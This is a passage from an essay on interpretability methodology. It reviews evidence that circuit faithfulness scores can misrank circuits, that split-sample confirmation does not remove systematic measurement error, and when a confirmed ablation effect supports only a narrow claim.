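A team can also confirm a score that doesn't measure what the team cares about. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined the faithfulness score for circuits. They ran four automated methods on four tasks, with separate prompts for finding circuits, scoring their faithfulness and testing them. To score faithfulness, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts and measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. To test a circuit, they counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, for one task, a correct answer.

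Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same method. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the test. Most of these reversals were small, with an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. Some must be due to chance, since each set had only 100 prompts. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can match the probabilities better overall and still give the wrong answer more often. When zeros replaced the activations outside the circuit, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse in 38 to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was nearly 12 points.

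Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements caused the reversals, because they change the inputs that the circuit's own parts receive. They selected 100 reversals that had appeared on both the scoring prompts and the test prompts, then restored some of the original signals to see whether this corrected the ranking. They grouped the signals by the part of the model that receives them and tried random selections of five sizes, from about 80% of the groups down to 5%. They accepted a correction only if it also worked on the test prompts, and across the five sizes they found at least one for 96 of the 100 reversals. Restoring most of the signals makes both circuits behave more like the full model, so the results for small restorations are more informative. When they restored about 5% of the groups, they found a correction on the scoring prompts for 72 reversals, and 60 of these held on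 the test prompts. Knowing how often the same search turns a right ranking into a wrong one would help show how specific the effect is.

Splitting the items does not remove an error that a measurement makes on every item. Bastani and colleagues prove this for a different problem, in which researchers use a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. Even with separate data for the two steps, a model that is too simple, or that regularisation pulls towards cautious predictions, can predict benefits that don't exist. They also simulated placing refugees in cities, using data in which no placement rule could beat random assignment, and a standard evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%. A team that both screens and confirms heads with attribution patching runs a similar risk, because the approximation can be wrong about a head in the same way on old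 and new prompts, so the confirmation should use direct ablation.

### The case for the narrower claim

A researcher could reply that none of this is a fault of the confirmation, which is meant to test whether ablating a chosen head has the stated effect, on average, on items that were not used to choose it. The experiment doesn't have to identify the head's role or rule out every other explanation, just as a drug trial doesn't have to explain how the drug works.

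This reply is right, provided the paper's claim is equally narrow. The narrow result is also useful in itself. Someone who wants to predict how removing eight heads will change a model's answers needs a reliable estimate of the effect, whatever the heads are doing. Researchers studying mechanisms also benefit from knowing that an effect exists before they spend months trying to explain it. The experiment on clock times would have made little sense if the damage from removing the five heads had appeared only because of how the screen selected them.

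The reply is weaker when a paper confirms an average effect on new items and then calls the component a "subtraction head" in its title, because that name needs evidence from other interventions.
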